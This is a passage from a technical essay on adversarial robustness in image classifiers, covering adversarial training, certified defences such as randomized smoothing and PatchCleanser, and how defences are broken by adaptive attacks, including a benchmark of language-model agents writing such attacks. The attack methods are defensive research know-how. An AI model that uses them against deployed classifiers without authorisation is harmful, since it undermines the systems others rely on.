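4. Update the weights and start again with the next batch.

Step 3 treats each perturbation as fixed, although changing the weights also changes which perturbation is worst. Danskin's theorem, a result in optimisation, shows that the gradient still points in a direction that lowers the worst-case loss if each perturbation is exactly the worst one. The theorem doesn't strictly apply here, since PGD only approximates the worst perturbation and the functions inside these networks have corners. In practice, the loss on attacked images still fell steadily during training.

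The method also depends on PGD getting close to the maximum loss. To check this, Mądry and colleagues ran the attack on a handful of images, starting from 100,000 random points for each. The runs for each image ended at many different perturbations but nearly the same loss. The team concluded that a network that resists PGD should resist any attack based on gradients. This has held up well for their CIFAR-10 network, which got 45.8% of images right under their strongest PGD test and 44.04% under the later AutoAttack.

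The network labelled 87.3% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 95.2% for the same design after ordinary training. On MNIST, with a much larger allowed change of 0.3, accuracy was 98.8% without an attack and 89.3% under the strongest one.

The method failed when either the attack or the network was too weak. Training on large perturbations from the single-step FGSM attack gave no resistance to PGD, because the network learned to handle only the narrow set of perturbations that FGSM produces. Very small networks trained against PGD gave every image the same label, although they could learn the task from ordinary images. A robust network has to correctly label every allowed alteration of each photograph, and a small network may not be able to form the complicated decision boundary this requires.

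### The cost in computing

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, count the extra work in forward passes, each of which runs an image through the network once. Ordinary training takes the equivalent of about three per image, one to get the answer and two for the backward pass. Ten PGD steps take about 20, since each needs a forward pass and a smaller backward pass that computes the gradient for the image but not for the weights. Their version of the method also needs one pass on the clean image before the attack and six for the final update, which brings the total to 27, or nine times the work of ordinary training.

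By the same count, a single-step attack would reduce the total to nine passes. But single-step training can suddenly fail partway through. The network still resists the attack it is training on but loses its resistance to stronger ones, which researchers call catastrophic overfitting. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) describes a fast method that failed in about half of its runs. With an added safeguard, all four CIFAR-10 runs succeeded. If the safeguard did nothing, there would still be about a 6% chance of all four succeeding, so the evidence for it is decent but not overwhelming. The resulting ResNet18 networks averaged 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack. The only method that scored higher in that comparison used several attack steps and needed several times as much computation.

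### The cost in ordinary accuracy

The invented classifier that used a bold outline and a faint pattern shows why robust networks make more mistakes on ordinary images. The outline averages ±1, the faint pattern averages ±0.1, and an attacker can change either by 0.2. If the classifier gives them the positive weights w<sub>1</sub> and w<sub>2</sub>, the correct class's average lead under the worst attack is proportional to

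$$(1-0.2)\,w_1+(0.1-0.2)\,w_2=0.8\,w_1-0.1\,w_2$$

Under attack, any weight on the faint pattern hurts the classifier, so adversarial training sets w<sub>2</sub> to zero. Accuracy under attack rises from 7.6% to 79%, but accuracy on ordinary images falls from 98.7% to 84% because the classifier no longer uses the faint pattern, which helped it on those images.

TRADES, a widely used variant, lets the developer choose how much to give up. It minimises

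$$J(f(x),y)+\beta\,\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\text{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(x+\delta)\big)$$

where f(x) now means the network's full list of confidences. The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean image. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the confidences change under attack, and it is zero if they don't change at all. The constant β sets how much that stability matters.

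Suppose two networks each choose between two labels. The first gives the correct label 90% confidence on a clean image and 60% under attack, while the second gives it 70% and 60%. With β at 1, the first network has the lower total loss, 0.33 against 0.38. With β at 5, the value that Bartoldson and colleagues use, the second has a much lower total loss, 0.46 against 1.24. A large β therefore favours networks whose confidence changes little under attack over networks that are more confident on clean images, which may partly explain why robust networks have low confidence on CIFAR-10 photographs.

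Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, trained the same networks with plain adversarial training and with TRADES. These are averages over three runs, with AutoAttack as the attack:

| Network and dataset | Plain, no attack | Plain, attacked | TRADES, no attack | TRADES, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 82.92% | 46.74% | 79.67% | 47.62% |
| WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10 | 87.49% | 50.96% | 85.35% | 51.88% |
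| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 56.56% | 25.02% | 55.39% | 24.51% |
| WideResNet-28-10, Tiny-ImageNet | 47.79% | 20.00% | 51.14% | 20.02% |

On CIFAR-10, the ResNet-18's clean accuracy fell by 3.25 points while its accuracy under attack rose by 0.88, which is worthwhile only if attacks are common. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of ten, both accuracies fell for the same network. With the larger network on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, TRADES improved clean accuracy and left accuracy under attack unchanged. So the variant doesn't reliably trade clean accuracy for accuracy under attack.

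Wang and colleagues also found that some training images don't need full-strength attacks. These images are so close to a decision boundary that an attack with a tenth of the usual budget could change the network's label for them. Weakening the attacks on them hardly affected the network's final robustness, and a suitable strength improved clean accuracy. Weakening the attacks on all the other images did a lot of damage. Their method uses milder attacks near the boundary and adds a term that encourages the network's answers to change smoothly between altered images. It raised the plain ResNet-18's clean and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by only about a point each, to 83.69% and 47.94%.

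### More pictures and larger networks

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, which is too few for this kind of training. In a typical example from *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), a ResNet-18's accuracy on attacked test images peaks just after the first reduction in the learning rate (the size of the weight updates) and then falls significantly. Researchers call this robust overfitting. More images help, and image generators can supply hundreds of millions of them.

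Bartoldson and colleagues measured how much pictures and network size each contribute. They trained networks with 6 to 316 million weights on 5 to 100 million generated images of varying quality, and fitted the resulting losses with the formula

$$L=\frac{A}{N^{a}}+\frac{B}{D^{b}}+E$$

N is the number of weights, D is the number of images, and the other letters are fitted constants. Increasing N and D shrinks the first two terms but not E, so E is the loss that would remain at any scale. Better images lower both B and E, but by their estimates, perfect generated images would lower E only from about 0.55 to about 0.5.

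According to the formula, the previous record holder was too large for the amount of data it had trained on. A network with 79 million weights instead of 267 million, trained with the same amount of computing, reached 71.59% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with the record holder's 70.69%. The largest run used 500 million images and reached 73.71% under AutoAttack and 93.68% on unaltered images. Another network, trained only on generated images, reached 71.7%.

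They also predict that accuracy under attack will level off at around 90%. Reaching that level with current methods would take about 10<sup>30</sup> arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of 2024. Their best network used a little over 10<sup>21</sup>, so the prediction applies their formula to about a billion times more computation than they tested. The formula is also based on only one family of networks and one small dataset. The prediction is a good reason to look for better methods, but I wouldn't put much trust in the exact ceiling.

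### Current results and what they cost

Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared the 186 adversarially trained models on RobustBench, the public ranking, with models that had ordinary training. The table shows the most robust model in each category, followed by how far the robust models' clean accuracy falls short on average:

| Test and limit | Best model, no attack | Best model, attacked | Average shortfall from the best ordinary model | Average shortfall from the same architecture |
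|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% | 12.0 points | 7.9 points |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% | 7.7 points | 4.0 points |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% | 29.5 points | 14.0 points |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% | 17.9 points | 8.5 points |

The last column is the fairer measure of how much adversarial training lowers scores, because the best ordinary models often have better architectures too. But it covers only the models for which Bunzel found an exact match, nine in the second row and ten in the third. For ImageNet, Bunzel took many of the ordinary models' scores from an older training recipe, so the real drop may be larger.

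The best robust CIFAR-10 model mislabels 6.4% of unattacked pictures, about 13 times the 0.5% that the best ordinary model mislabels. Under attack, the robust model mislabels about a quarter of the pictures.

Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has risen by about 30 points since 2017. The newest model in Bunzel's survey dates from 2024. A later paper, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Wang, 2026), reports 76.4% after adding a step to Bartoldson and colleagues' network. The step compares an image's activations with typical activations for each class. The evaluation used only a quarter of the test images and a reduced set of attacks, so it doesn't establish a new record. The added step also lowered clean accuracy from 93.7% to 91.9%.

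### Gradients that look like objects

When the gradient of a label's score is drawn as an image, it looks like static for an ordinary network but often shows recognisable outlines and parts of the object for an adversarially trained one. Researchers call gradients that show these features perceptually aligned.

The classifier with the outline and the faint pattern suggests a reason. The gradient of a linear score is its list of weights. That classifier's gradient consisted almost entirely of the faint pattern before adversarial training, and only the outline remains afterwards. The change is less complete in a deep network, but training still pushes the network to put little weight on patterns that an attacker can reverse within the budget.

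This fits two other results. Salvatore and colleagues started from noise, followed a very robust network's gradients, and got recognisable animals. Casper and colleagues made easily interpreted patches with the help of robust classifiers.

Transfer attacks provide further evidence that robust networks respond to different patterns than ordinary networks do. When Mądry and colleagues tested their robust CIFAR-10 network on PGD perturbations made for an ordinary network, its accuracy fell only from 87.3% to 86.0%. Perturbations made for a separately trained robust copy lowered it to 64.2%. The attacks' strength may explain some of this difference, but we would expect such a difference if ordinary networks share one set of fragile patterns and robust networks share another, more visible set.

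### Protection against patches and pasted objects

Adversarial training protects mainly against the kind of change used in training. Resisting changes of up to 8/255 per pixel doesn't show that a model can resist a patch that replaces a sixteenth of the picture, so developers worried about patches have to train on them.

Casper and colleagues tested training on attacked images in an appendix to their paper on feature-level attacks. They chose five pairs of similar labels, such as shark and whale, and treated the network as a classifier with only the two labels in each pair. For each pair they made 1,024 training images, half of them attacked, so that the network couldn't classify an image just by detecting a patch. Training raised accuracy by an average of 60 percentage points for patches and 42 across three types of attack. For patches, the gain was 38 points for shark and whale and 68 for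 frying pan and wok.

These gains are large, but telling two labels apart is much easier than choosing among 1,000. The appendix also doesn't say whether the final test used new images and new patches. If the test reused patches from training, the network may have partly memorised them. The results show that a network can learn to ignore this sort of patch, but they give little idea of how well it would resist a new one.

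The baseball is even harder to cover through training. Casper and colleagues say that failures caused by unusual combinations of natural objects fall outside the usual kind of robustness, and they expect training on a broader range of attacks to help. They didn't test training on pasted objects as a defence. It's unclear whether a robust network would be less likely to confuse stitching with teeth. It relies less on fine detail, which might help, but stitching is clearly visible, and the training objective gives a network no reason to stop using a visible pattern that works on its training photographs. Running the natural pictures found by SNAFUE through the robust ImageNet models on RobustBench would be an easy way to find out.

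The closest existing fix is probably PEEL, which adds or removes a misleading cue in pictures and retrains a network on them. Like training on patches, it requires identifying the cue first. There are far more possible objects to paste than directions to search with a gradient, so no training set could include them all.

### Faint changes that fool people

If a robust network's gradients depict objects, an attack that follows them should start to affect people too. Bartoldson and colleagues describe two earlier experiments that fit this prediction. In 2018, Elsayed and colleagues altered pictures by attacking ordinary convolutional networks, then showed them to people very briefly. People made more mistakes on the altered pictures, but small perturbations generally did not cause mistakes when people had enough time to look. In 2023, Gaziv and colleagues attacked robust networks instead, and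 found that small changes to detailed ImageNet photographs could make people choose the wrong category even with extra time. People were easier to fool when the attacked network was robust.

The first experiment shows that perturbations computed for a machine can also fool people, but the participants saw the images only briefly, which made them much harder to recognize. The second is more relevant to adversarial training, because people could look properly and still saw something else. It also means that a small perturbation budget doesn't guarantee that the right answer stays the same, although most research on norm-bounded attacks assumes it does.

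Bartoldson and colleagues checked this assumption on their own record-setting network. Under AutoAttack, the network misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Three members of the team labelled the attacked versions of those images, then the originals, rating their confidence as high or low each time. They got about 64% of the attacked versions right, roughly 25% below their score on the originals. GPT-4 got 44%.

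The team counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four judges (three people and GPT-4) labelled it correctly, or if one person gave the correct label with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images no longer showed their original class clearly, and some of these had become ambiguous. In 39% of the 727, the network and most of the people gave the same wrong answer, as with a picture of a horse that had come to look like something else. Perceptually aligned gradients explain these shared errors, since the attack had made the image look like a different object within a limit of 8/255.

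If people would have labelled the other 7,371 images correctly, their average accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%. Leaving out the 727 invalid images raises that to 96.46% and raises the network's score from 73.71% to 79.49%. The benchmark therefore makes robust networks look somewhat worse than they are. People would still do far better than the network on the remaining images, although nobody designed those images to fool people.

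The human score is close to the 90% ceiling in the scaling study, and Bartoldson and colleagues take this as a sign that invalid images cause the ceiling. That is plausible, but the match may be partly luck. The human score comes from three researchers who knew what they were testing, and it depends on which network the attack targeted. CIFAR-10 images are also only 32 pixels wide, so a small change can alter much of what is visible.

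### Pictures on which robust models disagree

The same picture can fool both a network and a person even if they have little else in common. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) therefore looked for pictures that robust networks classify differently, and asked people which network was right.

They used four ImageNet classifiers, two convolutional networks and two transformers, all trained against attacks with a budget of 4/255. For each pair of classifiers, they searched for a picture x that minimises

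$$-\log p_1(A\mid x)-\log p_2(B\mid x)$$

where p<sub>1</sub> and p<sub>2</sub> are the two classifiers' confidences, and A and B are two different labels, such as "lion" and "race car". The total is low only if the first classifier is confident of A while the second is confident of B.

Changing pixels freely tends to produce pictures that people can't recognise, so the search instead adjusted 130 numbers that control BigGAN, the image generator used for the feature-level patches. Of these, 128 set the generator's random input and two set the mixture of the labels A and B. The search tried 22 candidates at a time, moved towards the better ones, and needed no gradients. Six pairs of classifiers, 56 ordered pairs of labels and three pictures for each combination gave 1,008 pictures.

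Sixty people then chose between the two labels for 168 pictures each, without a time limit, and said whether they were certain, hesitating or guessing. Ten people judged every picture. The table shows how well different sources predicted an individual person's choice, where guessing would give 50%:

| Source of the prediction | Agreement with a person's choice |
|---|---|
| Each of the four classifiers, on pictures made to split it from another | 48.6% to 51.3% |
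| The same four, on pictures made to split two of the others | 64.6% to 72.0% |
| 17 other robust models from RobustBench, average | 67.3% |
| One other participant | 81.3% |
| Majority of the other participants, on the four classifiers' pictures | 85.0% to 86.8% |

The four scores in the first row must average 50%, however human-like the classifiers are, because the two classifiers compared on each picture gave opposite answers and each person's choice agreed with exactly one of them. The individual scores could still differ. In a simulation where one classifier matched human judgement as well as people's own consistency allowed, that classifier scored 85.5% to 87.9%. No real classifier stood out like this, so none of the four has boundaries much closer to people's than the others do.

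The pictures were also extremely unusual, since the search chose them because two classifiers disagreed. A score of about 50% means that a search can find pictures on which a robust model confidently gives one answer and people clearly see the other about half the time. It doesn't mean that the model disagrees with people on half of ordinary photographs.

Blurry pictures don't fully explain the disagreement. Even when all ten people chose the same label, the classifiers agreed with them only 45.3% to 54.5% of the time. When a person was certain, the classifiers agreed with that person 48.0% to 52.6% of the time, while the majority choice of the other people matched that person's choice more than 92% of the time. When Reznik and colleagues also took the strength of each answer into account, the two convolutional networks did slightly better than chance but far worse than other people.

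The 17 other models give a better idea of the general gap because the search hadn't targeted any of them. Their 67.3% agreement with people is about 55% of the way from guessing to the 81.3% agreement between two people. Two of these models agreed with each other only 67.2% of the time on the same pictures, so they don't share a single machine-like way of seeing, and each seems to place its boundaries somewhat differently. However, similar networks had already disagreed on these pictures, so the gap might be smaller on a random set of generated pictures.

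Greater robustness didn't bring the models closer to people either. Among the 17 models, neither accuracy under attack nor the number of weights had a significant relationship with human agreement, although anything short of a strong relationship would have been hard to detect with so few models. Among the original four, ResNet-101 agreed with people more often than Swin-L did on pictures made for other pairs, even though it was less accurate under AutoAttack (42.2% against 62.3%).

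The training objective makes this less surprising. It trains a network to keep its answer unchanged within a small box around each training photograph, but doesn't constrain its answers outside those boxes. A generated picture that is part lion and part race car lies far outside all of them. People easily give consistent answers about such pictures, but two networks can meet the same objective equally well and still have different decision boundaries outside the boxes.

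The comparison with people isn't entirely even, because researchers can run a search against a network but not against one person's visual system. Individual people may have odd weaknesses that nobody can search for. Comparing people with the 17 models avoids most of this problem, since the search targeted neither the models nor the participants.

Reznik and colleagues didn't test ordinary networks, so their results can't show whether adversarial training brought their models closer to human vision. An earlier experiment with simpler pictures suggests that it does help. Reznik and colleagues report that in 2020 Golan and colleagues made MNIST and CIFAR-10 images on which robust and ordinary networks disagreed, and people tended to side with the robust ones. In the same experiment, classifiers that also learned what images of each class look like predicted people's choices better than those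 that learned only to tell the classes apart. Nobody has yet shown that the same holds for boundaries between ImageNet classes.

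## Other defences and how they are tested

Adversarial training does not guarantee that a model will resist attack, because a better attack may succeed on an image even when every known one fails. A few other defences guarantee that the model's answer on a particular image will stay the same, but only under one narrow kind of change to the image. Most offer no guarantee, and many of those failed once somebody designed an attack specifically for them.

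### Voting over noisy copies

Randomized smoothing adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy, and returns the most common label. A perturbation much smaller than the noise can't change the labels of many copies. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, worked out how large a perturbation can be without changing the most common label.

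The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, independently for every input value. Let p<sub>A</sub> be the probability that the classifier gives a noisy copy the winning label, and p<sub>B</sub> the probability for the runner-up. Then no perturbation with an ℓ2 size below R can change the winner:

$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

Φ<sup>−1</sup>(p) is the point on a standard bell curve that has a share p of the area under the curve to its left. With σ = 0.5, p<sub>A</sub> = 0.9 and p<sub>B</sub> = 0.1, the two points are 1.28 and −1.28, so R is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64.

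The proof starts from the fact that the noisy copies form a cloud around the image, and a perturbation δ shifts the whole cloud. With two labels, the worst possible classifier has a flat boundary at right angles to δ, with all its mistakes on the side the cloud moves towards. The correct label's share of the votes then falls to

$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right)$$

In the example, a shift of 0.5 lowers it from 90% to 61%, and a shift of 0.64 lowers it to 50%, where the vote can flip. The proof assumes nothing about the network, so it applies to large ones too. R can't be made larger without knowing more than the two probabilities, because the worst-case classifier fails just beyond R.

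Nobody can compute these probabilities exactly for a deep network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate them:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies and pick the most common label.
2. Classify another 100,000 copies, count how many get that label, and compute a lower limit for p<sub>A</sub> that holds with 99.9% confidence.
3. If the limit is above one half, certify the radius σΦ<sup>−1</sup>(p<sub>A</sub>), which assumes that all the other votes go to a single rival. Otherwise, give no answer.

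Certifying one ImageNet photograph took 110 seconds on a graphics card of the time. Predicting a label without a certificate took 0.15 seconds with 100 copies, although the method then gave no answer for 12% of photographs. Because the method relies on sampling, it can certify a radius of at most about 3.8σ, even if all 100,000 copies get the same label.

*LipNeXt* (2026) objects to both the amount of computation and the small chance of a false certificate, which it considers unacceptable where security is critical. The computation seems the more serious problem, because a false certificate for one image in a thousand matters little when about half of the images get no useful certificate at all. *LipNeXt* instead uses a network whose logits can change only at a limited rate. If the gap between the top two logits is 2 and can shrink by at most 2 per unit of ℓ2 distance, the answer is safe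 up to a distance of 1, and a single run of the network shows this.

### How much a certificate covers

A radius of 0.64 is very small for a photograph. Spread evenly over 150,528 input values, it allows each to change by 0.64/√150,528, or about 0.4/255, which is less than half the smallest step an 8-bit image can store. Changing every value by 4/255, RobustBench's limit for ImageNet, gives an ℓ2 size of 6.1, nearly ten times as large.

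The certified radius still matters for the faintest attacks, since Carlini and Wagner's ℓ2 attack changed images by an average distance of only 0.96 to make an ordinary network give a randomly chosen label. But a pasted object of 50 by 50 pixels can easily have an ℓ2 size of 52. Certifying a radius that large with the same shares of the vote would take noise with a σ of about 40, on pixel values that run from 0 to 1, which would completely hide a whale in the image.

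More noise gives larger radii but also more mistakes, because ordinary classifiers do badly on noisy pictures. Cohen and colleagues trained their classifier on noisy photographs. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, instead used a diffusion model to remove the noise from each copy before passing it to an ordinary classifier. Running the denoiser once per copy was faster and more accurate than running it for hundreds of steps. They suspect that each extra step destroys some information about the original picture.

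These figures show certified accuracy on ImageNet, the share of photographs that a method labels correctly and certifies to at least the given ℓ2 radius. Each figure uses the best noise level for that radius.

| Radius | Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | Best classifier trained for smoothing, as of 2022 | Diffusion denoiser, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 57.0% | 71.1% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 44.6% | 54.3% |
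| 2.0 | 19% | 30.4% | 29.5% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 23.4% | 13.1% |

The denoiser helps most at small radii. Accuracy without an attack was 82.8% at the noise level used for a radius of 0.5, but 60.0% at the level used for radii of 2.0 and 3.0.

Recent papers mostly refine this approach. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) reports significantly better certificates after making the classifier more tolerant of the denoiser's distortions. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) chooses the noise level separately for each image, so one system can do well at both small and large radii.

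*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports much bigger gains on CIFAR-10, where it limits the ℓ1 size of a change, which is the sum of the changes to all pixel values. At an ℓ1 size of 3, enough to turn one pixel from black to white, its certified accuracy is 76.1% with one type of noise and 81.0% with another, compared with 29.2% for the best earlier method tested. The new method is also nearly ten times as fast, because it replaces much of the sampling with a calculation on a locally linear approximation of the network. Cohen and colleagues' proof doesn't need this approximation, so it gives a stronger guarantee. Because the reported gain is so large, it would be worth attacking the certified images to see whether any certificates fail.

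### Masking out a patch

An attacker can change the few pixels in a patch by any amount, so a certificate against patches has to limit the patch's area instead of its ℓ2 size. PatchCleanser, which Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal introduced in 2021, provides such a certificate by covering parts of the image. It works with any classifier and assumes a single square patch, which can be anywhere in the image.

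In the main ImageNet test, the patch covers 2% of the pixels, or about 32 by 32 in a 224 by 224 image. A grid of 36 overlapping masks, each 64 by 64 pixels, is then enough to ensure that at least one mask hides the whole patch, wherever it is. The defence works in two rounds:

1. Classify the image 36 times, with a different mask each time. If all the answers agree, return that label.
2. If they don't, take each masked image whose answer differs from the majority and add every second mask in turn. If its answer never changes, return that label. If no masked image passes this test, return the majority label.

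If the classifier labels the clean photograph correctly under every possible pair of masks, no patch of the assumed size can change the final answer. The mask that hides the patch gives the correct label, so the first-round masks can't all give the same wrong label. A wrong minority label fails the second round because one of the second masks hides the patch and restores the correct label. If the correct label is in the minority, the image with the patch hidden passes the second round, and its label becomes the final answer.

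PatchCleanser achieved 83.9% clean accuracy and 62.1% certified accuracy in this test. The certificate holds for every attack within the assumed size, including attacks designed with full knowledge of the defence.

The proof would also cover a pasted baseball, since it doesn't depend on what the patch shows. On a certified whale photograph, the answer would remain "grey whale" for any ball up to about 32 pixels wide. Covering a 50-pixel ball with the same number of masks would require larger masks, about 79 by 79 pixels. Two of those can hide a quarter of the photograph, so fewer photographs would pass the test. SNAFUE's patches, which cover about 15% of the picture, would be even harder to defend against. The proof also assumes a single patch, so it wouldn't cover a second ball elsewhere in the sea.

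### Cleaning the image first

Purification tries to remove a perturbation before the image reaches the classifier. JPEG compression is a simple way to do this because it discards fine detail, which contains much of a faint perturbation. Evans and colleagues found that compressing an attacked image can move it back across the decision boundary, but compressing a clean image moves it closer to the boundary, which helps an attacker who can alter the compressed version. On CIFAR-100, FGSM lowered a ResNet-18's accuracy to 23.4% on uncompressed images and 8.5% on compressed ones, with similar visible distortion. Some of that gap may come from the compression itself, which can blur a picture only 32 pixels wide.

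DiffPure, which Nie and colleagues proposed in 2022, is a more powerful version that uses a diffusion model. It adds enough noise to drown out the perturbation, then runs the diffusion model to remove the noise. The method is nearly the same as smoothing with a denoiser, except that it classifies one cleaned copy instead of taking a certified vote. Nie and colleagues reported about 71% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack with a budget of 8/255, which would have rivalled the best adversarially trained networks.

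The defence is hard to attack properly because a gradient has to pass through many denoising steps, and each run uses different random noise. In 2023, Lee and Kim lowered the figure to about 47% by using PGD with better gradients, averaged over several runs. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a survey of how researchers test defences, describes later work by Kassis and colleagues that found further errors in the gradients used for earlier tests. With correct gradients and repeated sampling, the robustness of diffusion purification collapsed, even when the defence took a majority vote over several cleaned copies. A separate team confirmed this with its own testing framework.

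Testing each image only once also makes a randomised defence look better than it is. Suppose each attacked image fools the defence in 30% of runs. Testing many such images once each would give an accuracy of about 70%, but an attacker who submits the same image ten times has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once.

These results don't contradict the certificates for smoothing, because the 8/255 budget allows an ℓ2 size of up to 1.74 on CIFAR-10, and even the best version of Carlini and colleagues' diffusion defence certified only 35.5% of images at a radius of 1.0.

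### Defences that hide the gradient

Gradient masking hides the gradient from an attacker without removing the adversarial images. Multiplying the logits by 100 can do this. A simpler way is to round every pixel value to the nearest tenth before classifying the image. Raising a value from 0.52 to 0.53 then changes nothing, because both round to 0.5. The gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere, and PGD has no direction to follow.

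Rounding does not make the image any safer, however. If the attacker raises every value by 0.02, about one in five crosses a rounding boundary and jumps by 0.1, so the average change after rounding is still 0.02. The attacker only needs to know which values to raise and which to lower. They can find out by running the real defence forwards, then computing the gradient as if the rounding step did nothing. Researchers call this method BPDA, for backward pass differentiable approximation.

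Athalye, Carlini and Wagner introduced BPDA in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018). They examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, and found that seven depended on gradient masking. Their attacks broke six of these completely and one partly. They used BPDA for steps without a useful gradient. For defences that used randomness, they averaged the gradient over many runs, the same method that helps a printed patch still work when photographed.

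These are adaptive attacks, which the attacker designs for one particular defence. For example, if a defence rejects suspicious images, the attacker adds the detector's score to the loss and looks for an image that fools both the detector and the classifier.

Researchers who proposed defences then began to test them with adaptive attacks, but this didn't solve the problem. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke thirteen defences from leading conferences, although their designers had attempted such tests. People may not look very hard for ways to break a defence they have just built, and an attack that deals with one step of it can easily miss another. In *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), Carlini, Rando and colleagues count more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later work showed to be ineffective.

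*TaFD* (Xie, He and Fang, 2026), a more recent paper, includes a reasonable test of its own defence. The defence first predicts what kind of attack has altered an image, then passes the image through filters trained for that kind. Selecting filters this way blocks the gradient, so the team used BPDA to get past it. On CIFAR-100, accuracy was 13.6% under a strong version of PGD and 37.4% under an attack that changes colours. A rival method scored 25.5% and 2.9% respectively. TaFD's results are more balanced, though 13.6% is still low. The prediction step is also an obvious target, because an attacker could look for a faint perturbation that the defence misclassifies as a colour change.

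### One defence and its re-evaluation

Fort and Lakshminarayanan's *Ensemble Everything Everywhere* (2024) seemed to achieve high robustness without adversarial training. The method gives a network several versions of each picture at different resolutions, with added noise and other small random changes. It takes predictions from the network's middle layers as well as the last one, because an attack on the final answer often leaves the middle layers' predictions intact. It then combines the predictions using a voting rule designed to keep any one layer from dominating.

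They reported about 48% accuracy on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack with a budget of 8/255, about five points better than the best dedicated defence at the time. The result was more convincing because the attacks also produced recognisable pictures of the target class, as they do for adversarially trained networks.

Jie Zhang, Nicholas Carlini, Florian Tramèr and others re-evaluated the defence later that year and found that its randomness and voting rule caused severe gradient masking. The random changes make each gradient noisy, so a single gradient is a poor guide for an attack. The voting rule can discard the predictions that an attack has started to change, which leaves little gradient to follow. The standard remedies are to average gradients over many runs and to optimise against a smoother voting rule before testing on the real one.

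With standard adaptive techniques, the team lowered accuracy from 62% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 to below 15% on both. AutoAttack had missed most of the adversarial images, as it can when a defence's output is partly random. The case also shows that gradients that look like objects don't prove robustness, because averaging over blurred and noisy versions of a picture may be enough to produce them.

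### AI agents as attackers

Adaptive attacks take expert work, and new defences appear faster than experts can test them. Carlini and colleagues built *AutoAdvExBench* to see whether language models could do this work. They found 211 suitably varied papers with public code, but could run the defences from only 46 of them, which gave 51 implementations. They added 24 simplified versions of published defences, written as course exercises.

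An agent gets the defence's code and 1,000 images, and has to write an attack that stays within the budget. The attack counts as a success if it reduces accuracy to less than half of its original level. The first version of the paper, from March 2025, tested models up to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The final version of *AutoAdvExBench*, from July, added newer ones:

| Attacker | Exercise defences broken | Real defences broken |
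|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best combination of agents | 87% | 37% |

The agents worked in four stages: run the defence, make it differentiable, try FGSM, and extend the attack to PGD. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 real defences to run correctly, obtained gradients from 22, and successfully attacked 13 with FGSM and 11 with PGD. Half of its 40 failures therefore came before it had a working copy of the defence to attack. None of the models in the March version broke any of the 16 defences written for an old release of TensorFlow, a machine learning library, because they kept calling functions that didn't exist in that release. One agent replaced a missing gradient with one that added up the pixels, which gave no useful direction.

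The best possible score is unknown and probably well below 100%, because some of the defences may really be robust. The original PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network, for instance, keeps just over half of its accuracy under AutoAttack, so even AutoAttack would count as failing against it. The agents that scored 37% also date from 2025, and coding agents have improved greatly since then. The attacks were already cheap in the March tests, at between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence.

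Agents can also tune existing attacks. In *ARMOR*, Lee, Korgialas and colleagues (2026) had language models adjust three attacks on deepfake detectors and blend their perturbations. One makes small changes throughout the picture, another changes a few pixels, and the third warps the picture slightly. With a budget of 8/255, the blend fooled a vision transformer on 39.6% of 710 fake images, compared with 19.6% for AutoAttack's version of PGD. But the blending step used the transformer's confidence as feedback, while PGD was optimised only on two substitute networks. The detectors also had no defence, so the result is only weak evidence of how well agents can break defences.

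Talluri's *AUTO-ART* combines more than 50 attacks with a quick check for gradient masking. When the check flagged a configuration, it was right 92% of the time. That makes it useful for deciding where to look, but the figure doesn't measure how many cases of masking the check missed.

### What a sound evaluation checks

No fixed list of attacks can prove that a defence works, but some simple checks expose many of the failures above. Several come from *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide by Carlini, Athalye and colleagues.

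- **The budget.** Accuracy should fall to chance once the budget is large enough to turn every image grey. If a defence still scores well, it must be causing the attack to fail.
- **The order of the attacks.** PGD should do at least as well as FGSM, and an attack with the weights should do at least as well as one without them. If Square Attack beats every gradient-based attack, the gradients are probably misleading.
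- **The effort.** Testers should add steps and restarts until the result stops changing.
- **The whole system.** The attack has to target every part of the defence together, including any denoiser, detector or voting rule, with a smooth substitute for any step that blocks the gradient.
- **Randomness.** Testers should average gradients over many runs and try each attacked image repeatedly. Talluri suggests at least 50 runs.
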